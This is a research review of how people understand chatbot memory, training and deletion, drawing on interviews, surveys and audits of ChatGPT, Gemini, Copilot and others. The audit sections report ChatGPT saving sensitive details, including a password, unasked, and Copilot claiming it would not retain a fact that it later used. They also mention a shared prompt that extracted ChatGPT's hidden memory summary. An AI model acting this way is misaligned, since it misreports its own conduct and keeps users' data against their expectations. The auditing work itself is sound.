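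The results for individual participants suggest that how people drew the chatbots can't be the main reason they worried more about Gemini. Nine people drew both Gemini and ChatGPT as agents, yet eight of them worried about Gemini and only three about ChatGPT. Google's reputation or the task itself may explain the difference. Gemini appeared to finish the booking on its own, while ChatGPT gave people a link to complete it on Expedia's site. Six participants thought ChatGPT didn't need a privacy notice because it hadn't asked them for anything sensitive.

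### What people mean by memory

OpenAI introduced product memory in ChatGPT in 2024, and researchers began to ask how people understood it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students, aged 19 to 27, for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching stored text and adding it to the context window. The interviews centred on ChatGPT, though many participants also used Chinese chatbots such as Kimi and Doubao. The researchers describe four views of memory but don't say how many people held each.

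Some participants thought of memory as a buffer that lasts for a single chat. One explained that it "exists in the same dialogue, but not across dialogues". This correctly describes the context window and any chatbot without a memory feature, but it was becoming outdated for ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT's memory can now reference all past conversations*, OpenAI made drawing on old chats the default, starting with paying subscribers. By July 2025, Axios was reporting on better memory for free users too. Its reporter had once asked for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, and ChatGPT had remembered the dislike ever since.

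Other participants thought that memory worked through further training. One wondered whether ChatGPT took old chats, relabelled them and put them back into the model. Product memory doesn't work that way, but companies do something similar with chat logs. This theory is more alarming than the single-chat buffer because it implies that private information could become a permanent part of a model that everybody uses.

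A third view was that the chatbot takes notes. One software engineering student imagined it picking out the points it needed from a conversation and putting them in a separate "memory", perhaps at the user's request. That is a good description of ChatGPT's saved memories. Another participant described the text growing as the chatbot added earlier messages to each new question, which is how the context window works.

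Finally, some people said they didn't know. One of them worked on AI research but had never used the memory feature. Another wasn't sure whether ChatGPT had one, and a third thought the feature meant uploading a document.

The buffer, training and notes theories each correctly describe one part of the product. Participants may therefore disagree less than they seem to, because "memory" can refer to any of these parts. Zhang, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that people mixed up different kinds of memory during the interviews. They also suggest that people who believe in the buffer may reveal more because they expect the chatbot to forget it soon. That seems likely, but they don't compare what people with different beliefs disclosed.

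Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Never Forgets*, asked 20 ChatGPT users how its memory differed from a person's. Participants thought its memory was detailed, accurate, unemotional and never forgot anything, and that, like human memory, it could help to build a relationship. Most were then unpleasantly surprised when they learned what ChatGPT remembered about them. A general belief that computers forget nothing doesn't prepare people to read a list of facts about themselves. Participants asked for memories that they could see, access and control more easily.

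"Unforgetting" is also too strong for today's products, which rewrite or delete some of what they hold.

Participants reacted more mildly in *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of how personal information affects the software that AI produces. Fourteen of the 20 looked through the memories ChatGPT had saved about them. They generally found them accurate, although some were outdated or came from one-off conversations. They worried more about privacy and whether ChatGPT should have kept them at all. The two studies don't contradict each other, since a memory can be accurate even if the user never meant ChatGPT to keep it. Even in this group, five people didn't know that information could pass from one chat to another, and eight weren't familiar with features such as Memory or Temporary Chat.

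### Where the theories come from

In *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) used focus groups to find out how laypeople build their theories of chatbots. The theories covered where chatbots get their knowledge, how they work, what they are like, and what users should expect of them. People built these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", by drawing conclusions from using a chatbot, and by comparing chatbots with familiar objects.

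The term "machine learning" could easily mislead people. Engineers use it for a way of making software in which most of the training happens before release. Someone who takes the term literally could reasonably conclude that the machine in front of them is learning and that they are teaching it.

The other studies contain many examples of trial and analogy. The woman who thought ChatGPT had a model just for her was reasoning from trial, because she had watched its answers improve. The comparison with a library is an analogy, as are "friend", "coach" and "personal tutor", which CNTI's interviewees also used. An analogy can bring in unstated assumptions. A human tutor remembers last week's lesson and gets to know the pupil, so a user who thinks of a chatbot as a tutor may expect it to do the same.

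People also take hints from a product's design. One participant in the 2023 interviews thought GitHub Copilot was safer than ChatGPT because it was "offline", but Copilot sends code to a model on a remote server. Zhang, Yao and colleagues suggest that a tool can feel private when it is built into a program on the user's computer. The Expedia icon gave a more accurate hint, since it showed people that another company was involved.

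Sometimes the chatbot's own answers reassure users. A man in the 2023 study asked ChatGPT whether it could explain his medical results in depth, and shared the details of his diagnosis after it said that it could. He was asking about its abilities, not its data handling, but users could easily also ask a chatbot whether it will keep their information private.

### What people do about it

Starting a new chat is the clearest case of a belief becoming a habit. Some of the Chinese participants did this when ChatGPT kept following a bad instruction. One complained that it kept changing their code to fit the first requirement, and solved this by starting "a completely new environment". This works if the instruction is only in the context window, but if product memory has saved it, it may return in the new chat.

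Withholding details is more common, at least in these samples. Fifteen of the 19 people in the 2023 study cleaned up what they typed. Ten left out or falsified sensitive information, including a woman who named a different college from the one she had attended. Two people removed personal details from emails before asking ChatGPT to improve them, then put the details back by hand. Four asked only general questions on at least some subjects, and five avoided certain tasks altogether. One man wanted financial advice but never felt comfortable describing his family's income, so he got generic answers and gave up.

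In the 2023 interviews, eight of the ten people who thought of their input as training data withheld details, but so did seven of the eight who thought of it as a quality signal. The interviews therefore don't support the idea that people withhold details because they think their input trains the model. People had other reasons to be careful. They worried about employers' rules, human reviewers, and friends or professors finding out that they had used AI.

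Some precautions protect people less than they think. The man with the Copilot story pasted an unpublished paper into ChatGPT only a sentence or a few at a time, so that it wouldn't remember all of it, but OpenAI would still have had all the pieces in its chat logs. Giving a false body weight was a sensible trick in 2023, but product memory could now save the false figure and use it in later diet advice.

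The woman who hesitated to share her account had the wrong theory in 2023, but she would have good reason to hesitate today because people who share an account also share its product memory. The effect is much like the one she feared, although no model is training on her individually.

CNTI's interviewees worried about privacy too, and mostly responded by leaving out medical, financial or identifying details. Two Americans suspected, probably correctly, that their full history of questions could identify them even without a name, but they took no further precautions. Other interviewees freely entered their full names, birth dates and medical documents.

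One Indian interviewee, who had nicknamed ChatGPT "Curler", corrected its mistakes and told it to learn from them. The correction would certainly stay in that conversation, and it might last longer because, as Axios explains, users can tell ChatGPT to "remember this". It wouldn't correct the model for anyone else. Some interviewees stayed loyal to one chatbot partly because they believed their long chat history helped it personalise its answers. That belief is well founded for a product with memory, and it makes switching to a rival harder.

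People can also fail to use a control because they don't know about it or doubt that it works. Only five of the 19 participants in the 2023 study knew they could opt out of training. Most could find a setting for this, but it also switched off their chat history, which deterred several of them. None found the separate form that let users opt out and keep their history. Six wrongly expected an opt-out to cover a single conversation, like a browser's incognito mode, though ChatGPT's Temporary Chat now does roughly that. In the Chinese study, one participant doubted that deleting a memory on screen would remove it from the company's database. Another rejected memory outright and wanted the chatbot to handle each task independently.

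### The typologies side by side

| Study | People and method | Beliefs found | Where they fit the products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yao and colleagues | 19 users, 2023; interviews and drawings | Replies: magic (4), super searcher (8), stochastic parrot (6). Training: quality signal (8), training data (10) | The parrot fits the model, and the searcher fits products with web search. Both training theories are partly right |
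| Wang and colleagues | 21 US users, around early 2024; booking task and drawings | Gemini: key player (4), medium (4), representation (4), agent (9). ChatGPT: agent (21) | Representation fits who holds Gemini's data. Agent leaves out the parent company |
| Zhang, Ma and colleagues | 18 Chinese users, published 2025; interviews | Memory as a single-chat buffer, more training, active note-taking or unknown (no counts) | The buffer fits the context window, training fits later use of chat logs, and note-taking fits product memory |
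| Chen and colleagues | 20 ChatGPT users, published 2026; interviews | Memory as unforgetting, detailed, accurate and unemotional (no counts) | Products do store details, but they also delete, update and get things wrong |
| Li and colleagues | Laypeople, published 2026; focus groups | Theories about knowledge and mechanisms, characteristics, and expectations (no counts) | Depends on the theory |
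| Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues | 53 users in the US and India, 2025; interviews with screen sharing | Chatbots "think" and "read"; a library; a neutral collector of sources (no counts) | Chatbots can fetch pages, but a link doesn't make the summary accurate |

These lists can't be merged because the researchers asked about different things. The same person could believe that ChatGPT searches a database for its answers, forgets everything when the chat closes and passes hotel bookings straight to Expedia. The woman who noticed her answers improving thought of ChatGPT both as a super searcher and as a model that trained on her input, which are separate theories in the table. Knowing that someone sees ChatGPT as a super searcher therefore reveals little about what they think happens to their data.

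### How far the interviews can be trusted

The five interview studies in the table cover 131 people in total, but no single question went to all of them. Even if the 19 people in the 2023 study had been a random sample of chatbot users, the true share of super searchers could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to two-thirds, given the eight (42%) in the study. *Ghost of the past* (2024) interviewed 40 people about privacy and chatbot memory, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of around 15 percentage points either way.

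None of these samples was random, which is a bigger problem than their size. Nine of the 19 people in the 2023 study had a technical background. At least 12 of Wang and colleagues' 21 participants had a bachelor's degree or higher, and Zhang, Ma and colleagues say their sample leans towards young, well-educated students. CNTI did more to vary its sample. According to its *About This Study*, it recruited extra people aged 55 and over in both countries, and extra Americans without a bachelor's degree, partway through the study.

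All these studies recruited people who already used chatbots or had at least tried one. People who avoid chatbots because they believe a chatbot learns everything would not have qualified. One person who passed the screening for the 2023 study withdrew over concerns about sharing sensitive data. By favouring regular users, the researchers also missed many people who have no theory at all.

A belief may also form during the interview. A woman whom Zhang, Yao and colleagues placed in the magic group told them, "I just use it. I mean, I never thought about that before." She then had to draw the system. Wang and colleagues asked people to show which entities handled their data, which invites them to add some. It's hard to separate what participants already believed from what the task suggested, as with the cards that interviewers gave to social media users. The 2023 interviewers also asked participants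 how they felt about training and memorisation only after showing them a diagram of how the system really works.

The neat categories are partly the researchers' work. In the Chinese study, one participant appears both among those who described an active process and among those who admitted to not understanding memory. Both classifications could be correct, because a person can offer a guess and know that it's a guess. But the overlap means the types are less distinct than they look in a table.

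Some of the products in these studies have since disappeared or changed. OpenAI has replaced the add-ons that Wang and colleagues tested, and by the time the paper was ready, both companies had stopped their chatbots from asking for financial information. ChatGPT now has memory across chats. The same answer could therefore have been right in 2023 and wrong in 2026.

For these reasons, the counts describe only the participants, and a survey is needed to show how common a belief is. CNTI reports a theme if at least three interviewees in one country shared it, and warns that its interviews can't show how frequent a behaviour is. It says it therefore avoids quantitative terms, but its report still uses "most" and even "well over half", which readers could easily mistake for estimates about the public.

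The interviews are better evidence of which beliefs exist. Zhang, Yao and colleagues stopped interviewing people when they were no longer learning anything new, so their list probably covers the main ideas among regular users in 2023. It couldn't include theories about a memory feature that OpenAI hadn't yet released.

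## Surveys of what the public believes

Some interviewees thought a chatbot looks up its answers, and others thought it trains on whatever they type. Larger surveys give some idea of how common these beliefs are. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults and weighted the results to match the population. The institute's write-up focused on attitudes to AI, but it also released the full dataset. In *How do people think AI works* (2026), the education scholar Punya Mishra used that data to work out what people thought a chatbot was doing.

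### What happens when someone asks a question

When pollsters asked what chatbots do, 86% of respondents chose writing and answering questions with text, and only a few chose playing video games, controlling robots or managing spreadsheets. People did much worse on a question about what AI is doing when it responds.

| Answer | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
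| Guessing what words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing the question to a human, who writes the answer | 6% |

Mishra counts only word prediction as correct. Some of the people who chose the script may have been thinking of older customer-service bots they had used, which often did follow scripts.

On another question, about how AI learns to write, 39% chose the best answer, that it read huge amounts of text from books, websites and articles. A third of respondents thought that programmers had written down rules for how to write, and 23% thought that people had typed in answers to millions of questions. The last group was partly right, since in the later stage of training developers do use example answers that people have written.

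Using chatbots seems to teach people little about what happens when they ask a question. Among regular users, 27% chose word prediction and 44% chose the database, almost the same as in the whole sample. But frequent users, like college graduates, did better on how AI learns to write. Asked what it means for AI to "hallucinate", 52% of non-users answered correctly, compared with 49% of users. Mishra calls this surprising, but it may be chance. About 30% of the sample, roughly 690 people, used chatbots at least sometimes, and 42%, roughly 970, had never used one. With groups of that size, sampling alone could easily produce a difference of up to about five points.

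### How many people were guessing

Someone who picks one of four answers at random will be right a quarter of the time, so 28% is barely better than luck. There is a standard correction for this. Suppose that a share *k* of people know the answer and that everyone else picks at random from *m* options. The share who get it right, *p*, is then

p = k + (1 − k)/m

because one in every *m* guessers is lucky. Rearranging gives

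k = (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

For this question, *p* is 0.28 and *m* is 4, so *k* is 0.03 divided by 0.75, or 0.04. By this method, only about 4% of American adults knew that chatbots predict words. The poll's margin of error of 3.2 percentage points must also be divided by 0.75, which makes it about 4.3 points, so the figure could be anywhere from zero to about 8%.

But the poll's results contradict the assumption behind the formula. If 96% of people had guessed at random, each of the three wrong answers would have got about 24%, but the database got 45% and the human writer got 6%. Many people evidently chose the database because they believed in it or it sounded likely. The formula counts them as guessers and so subtracts a share of supposed lucky guesses from the people who really knew.

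Suppose, as an extreme case, that 10 of 100 people know the answer and the other 90 are sure that it is the database. Nobody guesses and 10% answer correctly, but the formula puts the share who know at minus 20%.

The least popular answer gives another rough estimate of guessing. If the 6% who chose the human writer were all guessing, and guessers spread themselves evenly over the four answers, then another 6% of the sample chose each of the other answers by luck. That leaves 22% who knew about word prediction and 39% who believed in the database. But guessers may have dismissed the human writer as silly and spread themselves evenly over the other three answers. In that case, up to 21% of the sample, the share who chose the script, could have chosen each of those three by luck, and as few as 7% would have known the right answer. The four shares add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a "don't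 know" answer that might have separated the guessers from the believers.

The share of people who knew the right answer could be 7% or 22%, depending on how people guessed. The 17-point gap between the database answer and the right answer is more dependable, because lucky guesses add equally to both answers under either assumption.

Guessing is an even bigger problem with true-or-false statements. In July 2026, the Rutgers-led National AI Opinion Monitor gave 12 statements about AI to 5,154 American adults. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, they got an average of 48% right, while random guessing would average 50%. That doesn't mean they knew nothing, since some of the false statements may have been popular misconceptions, and they may have been able to answer "not sure", as they could in the monitor's late-2024 survey.

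That earlier survey used eight statements, three of them true. Rutgers' *Survey Highlights an Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence in the U.S* classifies the 23% of people who got at least five right as having high knowledge. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at least five right 36% of the time.

The monitor gives better evidence about confidence. In 2026, 59% of Americans said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. Among daily users, 82% said so, but they averaged only 49% on the statements. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the report, concludes that use seems to increase confidence much faster than knowledge. The figures fit that conclusion, although people who already feel confident about technology may also be more likely to start using AI.

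### What "database" and "hallucinate" mean to people

The database answer is less wrong than the scoring suggests, because chatbots with web search do look things up. Some people who gave that answer may also have been describing what they use AI for rather than what it does. Ipsos (2026) found that 80% of 1,032 American AI users had used AI to look up information or get recommendations. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 60% of those polled had used it to look up the answer to a question, compared with 40% for the next most common task, getting clarification on complex topics.

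"The exact answer in a database" describes web search poorly, but it was the best option available to a respondent who had web search in mind. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) includes a similar four-option question that checked whether participants understood an explanation of language models. Its wrong answers were copying text, using search engines and following strict rules. If a pollster put those options to the public, many who chose the database would probably choose search engines instead, and they would be partly right about chatbots with web search.

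Even the approved answer is open to dispute, since Lin counts next-token prediction as one of the six misconceptions mentioned in the paper's title. The word "guessing" also makes the process sound careless, which may have put off people who knew that chatbots often get things right.

People can also choose a ready-made answer that they wouldn't have thought of themselves. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults what they think AI is. Only 3% gave answers about search engines, 6% mentioned generative AI or language models, and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. Pew asked about AI in general, so this doesn't contradict the 45%, but it suggests that many people have no particular mechanism in mind until a pollster offers them one.

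In the Searchlight poll, 51% knew that "hallucinate" refers to AI making things up, while 21% thought it means that the AI creates images in its mind and 18% that too many questions have overwhelmed it. The question tested whether people knew the term, so it doesn't establish Mishra's conclusion that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up. Someone can know that chatbots make mistakes without knowing the word for it.

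Surveys in plainer language produce different results. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,503 American adults surveyed in May 2025 said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (2026). Only 39.7% said they knew what people mean when they say AI is hallucinating, but 74.4% agreed that an AI might be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer. Just 8.6% believed that an AI connected to the internet will never make things up.

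These results bear on Mishra's worry that people who believe in the database will trust chatbots too much. If the two samples are comparable, at least 19% of Americans both believe in the database and accept that a definitive answer can be wrong, because 45% and 74.4% add up to 119.4%. The two beliefs are compatible, since a database can hold errors. People can also trust a source they know to be fallible. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults and found that between 63% and 70% trust the accuracy of what chatbots tell them at least somewhat, depending on whether the subject is, for example, health or elections.

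A survey's introduction can also influence the answers. Eom and colleagues began by telling respondents that AI makes it possible for machines to "learn" and change, which would have biased answers to any later question about whether chatbots learn from their users. They did include the statement that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 41.5% agreed while 33.3% disagreed. Some respondents may have taken "humans" to mean the programmers who write the rules, and others the users who type the requests.

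### Opting out of training

The most detailed figures on beliefs about training and deletion come from the United Kingdom. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 people who used a chatbot at least once a month. They recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, with an advertisement that didn't mention privacy. Participants saw the settings page of a fictional chatbot called ConvoGenie, so that their opinions of OpenAI or Google wouldn't affect their answers. Some people in a pilot study had never heard of model training, so the researchers added a short definition at the start. The results therefore probably overstate people's knowledge a little.

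The settings page had a switch labelled "Chat history and training". When asked what would happen if they turned it off, 54% of participants correctly expected the company to stop training on their data but the model to keep the patterns it had already learned. Another 36% expected the model to lose those patterns as well, which would require unlearning. The other 10% thought the company would keep training on their data. They were wrong about the setting, although OpenAI may still train on a conversation that an opted-out user has rated.

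These percentages are approximate because only 211 people took part. The standard error of a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for the 36% is √(0.36 × 0.64/211), or about 0.033. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, about 6.5 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 29.5% to 42.5%. The same calculation gives a range of about 47% to 61% for the 54%, so it isn't certain that most users understand the opt-out.

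The formula accounts only for random sampling error. It doesn't account for respondents having signed up to answer surveys online, or for about 70% of them having a degree. It also doesn't account for the effect of the switch's label. Someone who turns off "chat history" might reasonably expect the company to remove some old data, and the 36% might have been lower if the label had mentioned only training.

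Only 28.9% of participants (61 people) knew beforehand that they could opt out, and 7.1% (15 people) had done so. If all 15 were among the 61 who knew, then 46 people knew about the setting but had not opted out, so lack of awareness can't fully explain why so few did. Malki and colleagues estimate that the odds of opting out were almost 18 times higher for people who used several chatbots, but with only 15 cases, a few different answers could change that estimate greatly.

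Malki and colleagues described ten situations, such as a cyberattack on the company's database or the company selling credit agencies predictions based on a user's budgeting chats, and asked participants how concerned they were about each. Training on users' chats worried them least. 73.9% were unconcerned or only slightly concerned, although 75.8% had thought about it before. The researchers suspect that people took "training" to mean improving the app generally, without realising that a model can memorise text. That would explain why most participants had already thought about training, when few people in the 2023 interviews had brought up memorisation unprompted.

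### Deleting chats

People expected more from deletion than from opting out. Malki and colleagues asked when each of several things would happen after a user pressed "Delete all chats" or "Delete account". They offered six answers, from "immediately" to "never".

| What participants expected | Immediately | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| After deleting all chats, the company permanently deletes them | 76.4% | 18.4% | 5.2% |
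| After deleting all chats, the model loses the patterns it learned from them | 31.8% | 20.8% | 47.4% |
| After deleting the account, the company permanently deletes the chats | 71.1% | 22.3% | 6.6% |
| After deleting the account, the model loses the patterns it learned from the user | 33.1% | 20.9% | 46.0% |

More than three-quarters of respondents thought that deleting their chats would immediately and permanently erase them, but OpenAI and Anthropic can take up to 30 days in ordinary cases and longer in some others. Respondents who expected a delay of days or weeks were more accurate. Deleting stored memories also doesn't always stop a product from using what they contained. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) found that ChatGPT could still bring up personal details after a user had deleted all its memories.

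Just over half of participants (52.6%) expected that deleting their chats would sooner or later remove what the model had learned from them, compared with 36% who expected this from opting out. Deletion sounds more final, but the answer options may also have contributed to the difference. Five of the six answers about deletion meant that the model would eventually lose what it had learned, compared with one of the three answers about opting out. The small group who expected this to take years had some reason to, because companies eventually retire their models, along with everything those models learned.

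Later in the same survey, participants considered a situation in which information stays in a model after someone has deleted the original, and 98.1% said this was possible. At least half the sample must therefore have said that a model would lose what it had learned from deleted chats, and then accepted that a model can keep deleted information. Few people will call something impossible when a researcher has just described it to them, so asking people only what is "possible" will make the public look better informed than it is.

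Some people also misunderstand how to delete their data. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) looked at women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Some assumed that typing a message such as "Delete" would remove their data. In a product with memory, a request like that might remove a saved memory, but not the chat itself.

### What people think their words give away

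Among Malki and colleagues' participants, 27% had removed sensitive information from their prompts. Most of those who described their methods felt confident that these worked, but a few participants worried that a chatbot might infer things they hadn't told it.

Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested how well people can judge what a language model could infer about a writer from a text. Each of 240 Americans read four short texts, each of which implied one fact about its writer, such as age, occupation or relationship status. Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each of eight such facts, and did only slightly better than chance. The researchers then told them which fact the text revealed and asked them to rewrite the text so that a model could no longer infer it. Only 28% of the rewrites succeeded. Paraphrasing was the most common method and the least effective,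 while making the text vaguer or more general worked better.

The texts were artificial comments written to resemble online posts, so people might do better with their own messages because they know what they are trying to hide. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that leaving out a name is enough to protect privacy. It also shows the value of giving people a task. If they had only been asked whether they protect their privacy, the 72% of rewrites that failed would have been counted as successful precautions.

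### Whether one person's chats affect another's

Pollsters have rarely asked directly about cross-user influence. The National AI Opinion Monitor may have done so in 2026, but Rutgers' announcement doesn't list the survey's 12 statements. The closest question comes from Malki and colleagues, who asked about ten situations, including one in which a technically skilled user forces a chatbot to reveal other people's personal data and chat histories. Of the respondents, 68.2% thought this was possible, though only 26.5% had considered it before, and 42% were quite or very concerned about it.

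That question is about an attack, so we can't learn from it what people expect from ordinary use, or how they thought the attack would work. A person who said yes might have been thinking of text the model had memorised, or of a fault that opened one customer's history to another. Answers to broader questions are even harder to interpret. Search Engine Journal reports that about seven in ten Americans in a Pew survey expect AI to make personal information less secure, which could cover anything from hackers to advertising.

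Pollsters could ask a more useful question about a particular case, such as whether correcting a chatbot's mistake today will change the answer a stranger gets tomorrow, and whether it might change the answer a stranger gets next year. Someone who understands that companies train later models on stored chats would answer "no" to the first part and "possibly" to the second, while someone who believes in live learning would answer "yes" to both.

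The surveys that ask about mechanisms in this much detail come from the United States and the United Kingdom. The public-opinion chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* draws on polls from more than 30 countries, but its headings cover feelings towards AI, trust, regulation and AI's effect on jobs.

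## Audits of what chatbots store and delete

ChatGPT users can read their own saved memories in the settings, but one person's list doesn't show what the product usually keeps. To find that out, some researchers have collected the records of hundreds of users. Others have used test accounts to tell chatbots invented facts, then deleted those facts and checked whether they reappeared.

### Donated chats

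In data donation, people get a copy of their own data from a company and give it to researchers. European data protection law (the GDPR) gives people a right to such a copy, and ChatGPT has a built-in export feature. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected the histories of 300 users this way. An export contains the conversations, so researchers can compare a stored memory with the message that led to it instead of relying on what people recall.

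An export doesn't show what else the company holds, such as copies of deleted chats, or whether the company has used a conversation for training. Donors may also leave conversations out, as *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) acknowledges its own participants may have done.

People who agree to donate may also differ from those who don't. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) looked at users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters. The 237 who donated their chats were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves. If ChatGPT donors are similar, the memories ChatGPT stores about them will be more revealing than most people's. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found that ChatGPT donors and non-donors used it almost equally often (medians of 0.252 and 0.259 conversations a day), but it compared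 only established users.

### Notes the user didn't ask for

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) analysed the exports of 80 of the 300 users. Whenever ChatGPT saved a memory, the export recorded a message from an internal tool called "bio". The researchers used these messages to find 2,050 memories, belonging to 65 of the 80 users, and traced each one back to what the user had just typed.

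84 of these memories (4%) followed a message containing a phrase such as "remember", "note that" or "save". ChatGPT created the other 96% without a detectable request, though some users may have welcomed them. The true share of requests may be a little higher, because the phrases the paper lists are English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. Still, the figure contradicts the belief that ChatGPT saves only what a user tells it to.

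Under the GDPR's definitions, 28% of the memories contained personal data, and 7% contained data in specially protected categories such as health, religion or sexual orientation. Of the people with any memories, 91% had at least one containing personal data and 54% had at least one in a protected category, most often health. According to OpenAI's documentation at the time, ChatGPT was trained not to remember sensitive information unless the user asked. The percentages are rough because a language model labelled the memories, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 memories.

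Of the memories, 52% described a state of mind. One recorded that the user feared failure, particularly in major career decisions. But nearly three-quarters of this group recorded desires, which presumably include many ordinary wishes, such as wanting more energy.

Dash and colleagues found that, on average, 84% of the words in a memory appear somewhere in the user's history. They describe this as 84% of memories being directly grounded in what users wrote, but the test is lenient because a long history contains most common words. The figure falls to 47% when each memory is compared only with the message that triggered it. A language model also judged whether each memory followed from the conversations, which is a better guide. It rated 77% of memories as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. When one person asked for "bands like Nirvana",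 ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", a reasonable guess but not something the user had said. Some memories may have been rated too low because the judging model couldn't see files that users had uploaded.

Memory software can also attribute an assistant's words to the user. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a case in which an assistant made a suggestion and the user changed the subject by asking when their passport expired. LangMem, a memory tool for developers, then stored the suggestion as the user's preference.

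Users can make such notes less personal by rewording their requests. Dash and colleagues trained models to do the rewording, for example by turning "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on about 36 requests, the researchers judged almost all the new versions more private, and around nine in ten still got a useful answer.

### Mostly dull, with exceptions

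Garimella's larger 2026 audit, *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, covered 12,112 memories from 766 users. The users came from a panel that *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) describes as 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, about two-thirds of them men. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which uses the same panel, warns that the panel isn't demographically representative.

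About 65% of the memories contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how someone worked, such as a wish for concise replies. Names appeared in 14.6%, jobs or other economic details in 5.8%, and locations in 4.2%. Only 0.6% of the memories showed any sign that the user had asked for them to be saved.

Garimella classed 84 memories (0.7%), from 46 people, as highly sensitive. One contained the username and password for a student's homework database. Another contained an access token for a company's analytics account. Others listed psychiatric drugs and their doses, or recorded missed mortgage payments and a threat of foreclosure. In each case, ChatGPT kept details that the user had probably typed to get help with something.

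More than a quarter of the users also had memories that identified someone else, such as a child, a former partner or a colleague. These people can't view or delete the memories about them. A user who gives a false name to protect their own privacy may still type their daughter's real name.

Individually harmless notes can identify someone when combined. Garimella gives the example of a person from Berlin who is a senior data engineer at SAP and whose wife, Maria, is pregnant. A language model rated 83% of the 577 users with at least three memories at medium risk of re-identification and 2.3% at high risk. These are only estimates, because nobody tried to identify the users. Garimella calls the analysis a first pass done in a few hours with AI coding tools for less than $10, and warns that it may contain errors. But its main results fit those of Dash and colleagues, whose sample was mostly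 European and American.

### What the list leaves out

Both audits counted individual memories, but by then ChatGPT could also draw on a user's past chats. Willison (2025) explains in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of those chats and added it to the context window at the start of each new chat. He could read and delete the individual memories, but he had no such control over the summary.

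Willison's first clue was the unwanted "Half Moon Bay" sign in his dog picture. The summary then spoiled his test of whether a model could work out where a photo had been taken. He realised that the model could infer from his earlier chats that he lived in Half Moon Bay, so he had to start again. Anyone who compares chatbots by asking each the same question could have this problem without noticing.

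Willison used a prompt that another user had shared to make ChatGPT print the summary. The summary included his fondness for pelicans, the average length of his messages and a count of his "bad" interactions. He found it detailed but mostly sensible. In August 2025 OpenAI released a version of the project-only memory he had asked for.

*FORGETMENOT* measured the gap between what users can see and what a product can recall. In June and July 2026, the researchers used free accounts to tell five chatbots about invented people, each with 83 personal details. They chose unusual details that a chatbot was unlikely to guess. They then deleted the chats but not the saved memory, looked at the list of memories, asked "What do you remember about me?", and finally asked about each detail separately.

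| Product | Details in the visible list | Details in the general answer | Details recalled when asked one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 31% | 71% |
| Claude | 25% | 6% | 25% |
| Replika | 39% | 42% | 48% |
| Copilot | No details shown | 18% | 35% |
| Gemini | No details shown | 17% | 30% |

On average, asking about details one by one recovered 21 percentage points more of them than the visible list did, but that average includes two products that showed nothing. Among the three that did show details, the gap averaged about 14 points, and Claude had no gap. The researchers attribute the gap to hidden memory, though some of the extra details might have come from chats that the company had not finished deleting.

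Pasted text could also cause a chatbot to store more details. When the researchers pasted in documents containing words such as "remember" and asked for help with the text, the share of details that Copilot stored rose from 40% to 65%. A user who asks a chatbot to summarise a colleague's email might trigger this without meaning to.

### Testing whether a system has forgotten

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) tested whether a language model could delete facts on request. The study gave the model facts about 100 invented people and asked questions about them. It then asked the model to remove one fact about each person and repeated the question about that fact. If the deletion worked, the model should answer no better than one that was never given the fact.

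Two small OpenAI models with conversation memory answered every question correctly before they were asked to forget the answers, and still got 96% and 98.5% right afterwards. Versions without memory got only 1% to 2% right. In a second test, about fictitious authors, one model's score rose from 89% to 95% after the request. Ohrimenko suggests that the request itself caused the rise, since "forget that she was born in Kuwait City" puts the birthplace back in the context window.

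These were test systems, not the products people use. The models had an instruction to remove things when asked, but the paper doesn't mention any tool that would have let them do it, so the failure is unsurprising. It still shows what can happen when a chatbot treats a deletion request as just another message.

The study also gives one example each from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, all from August 2026. A user told ChatGPT a fact and then asked it to forget, but the fact reappeared in the next exchange. With Copilot, the user also removed the fact from "Saved memories". Copilot replied that it would not retain the fact, but a later answer referred to it because it was still in the chat history. Single examples can't show how often this happens.

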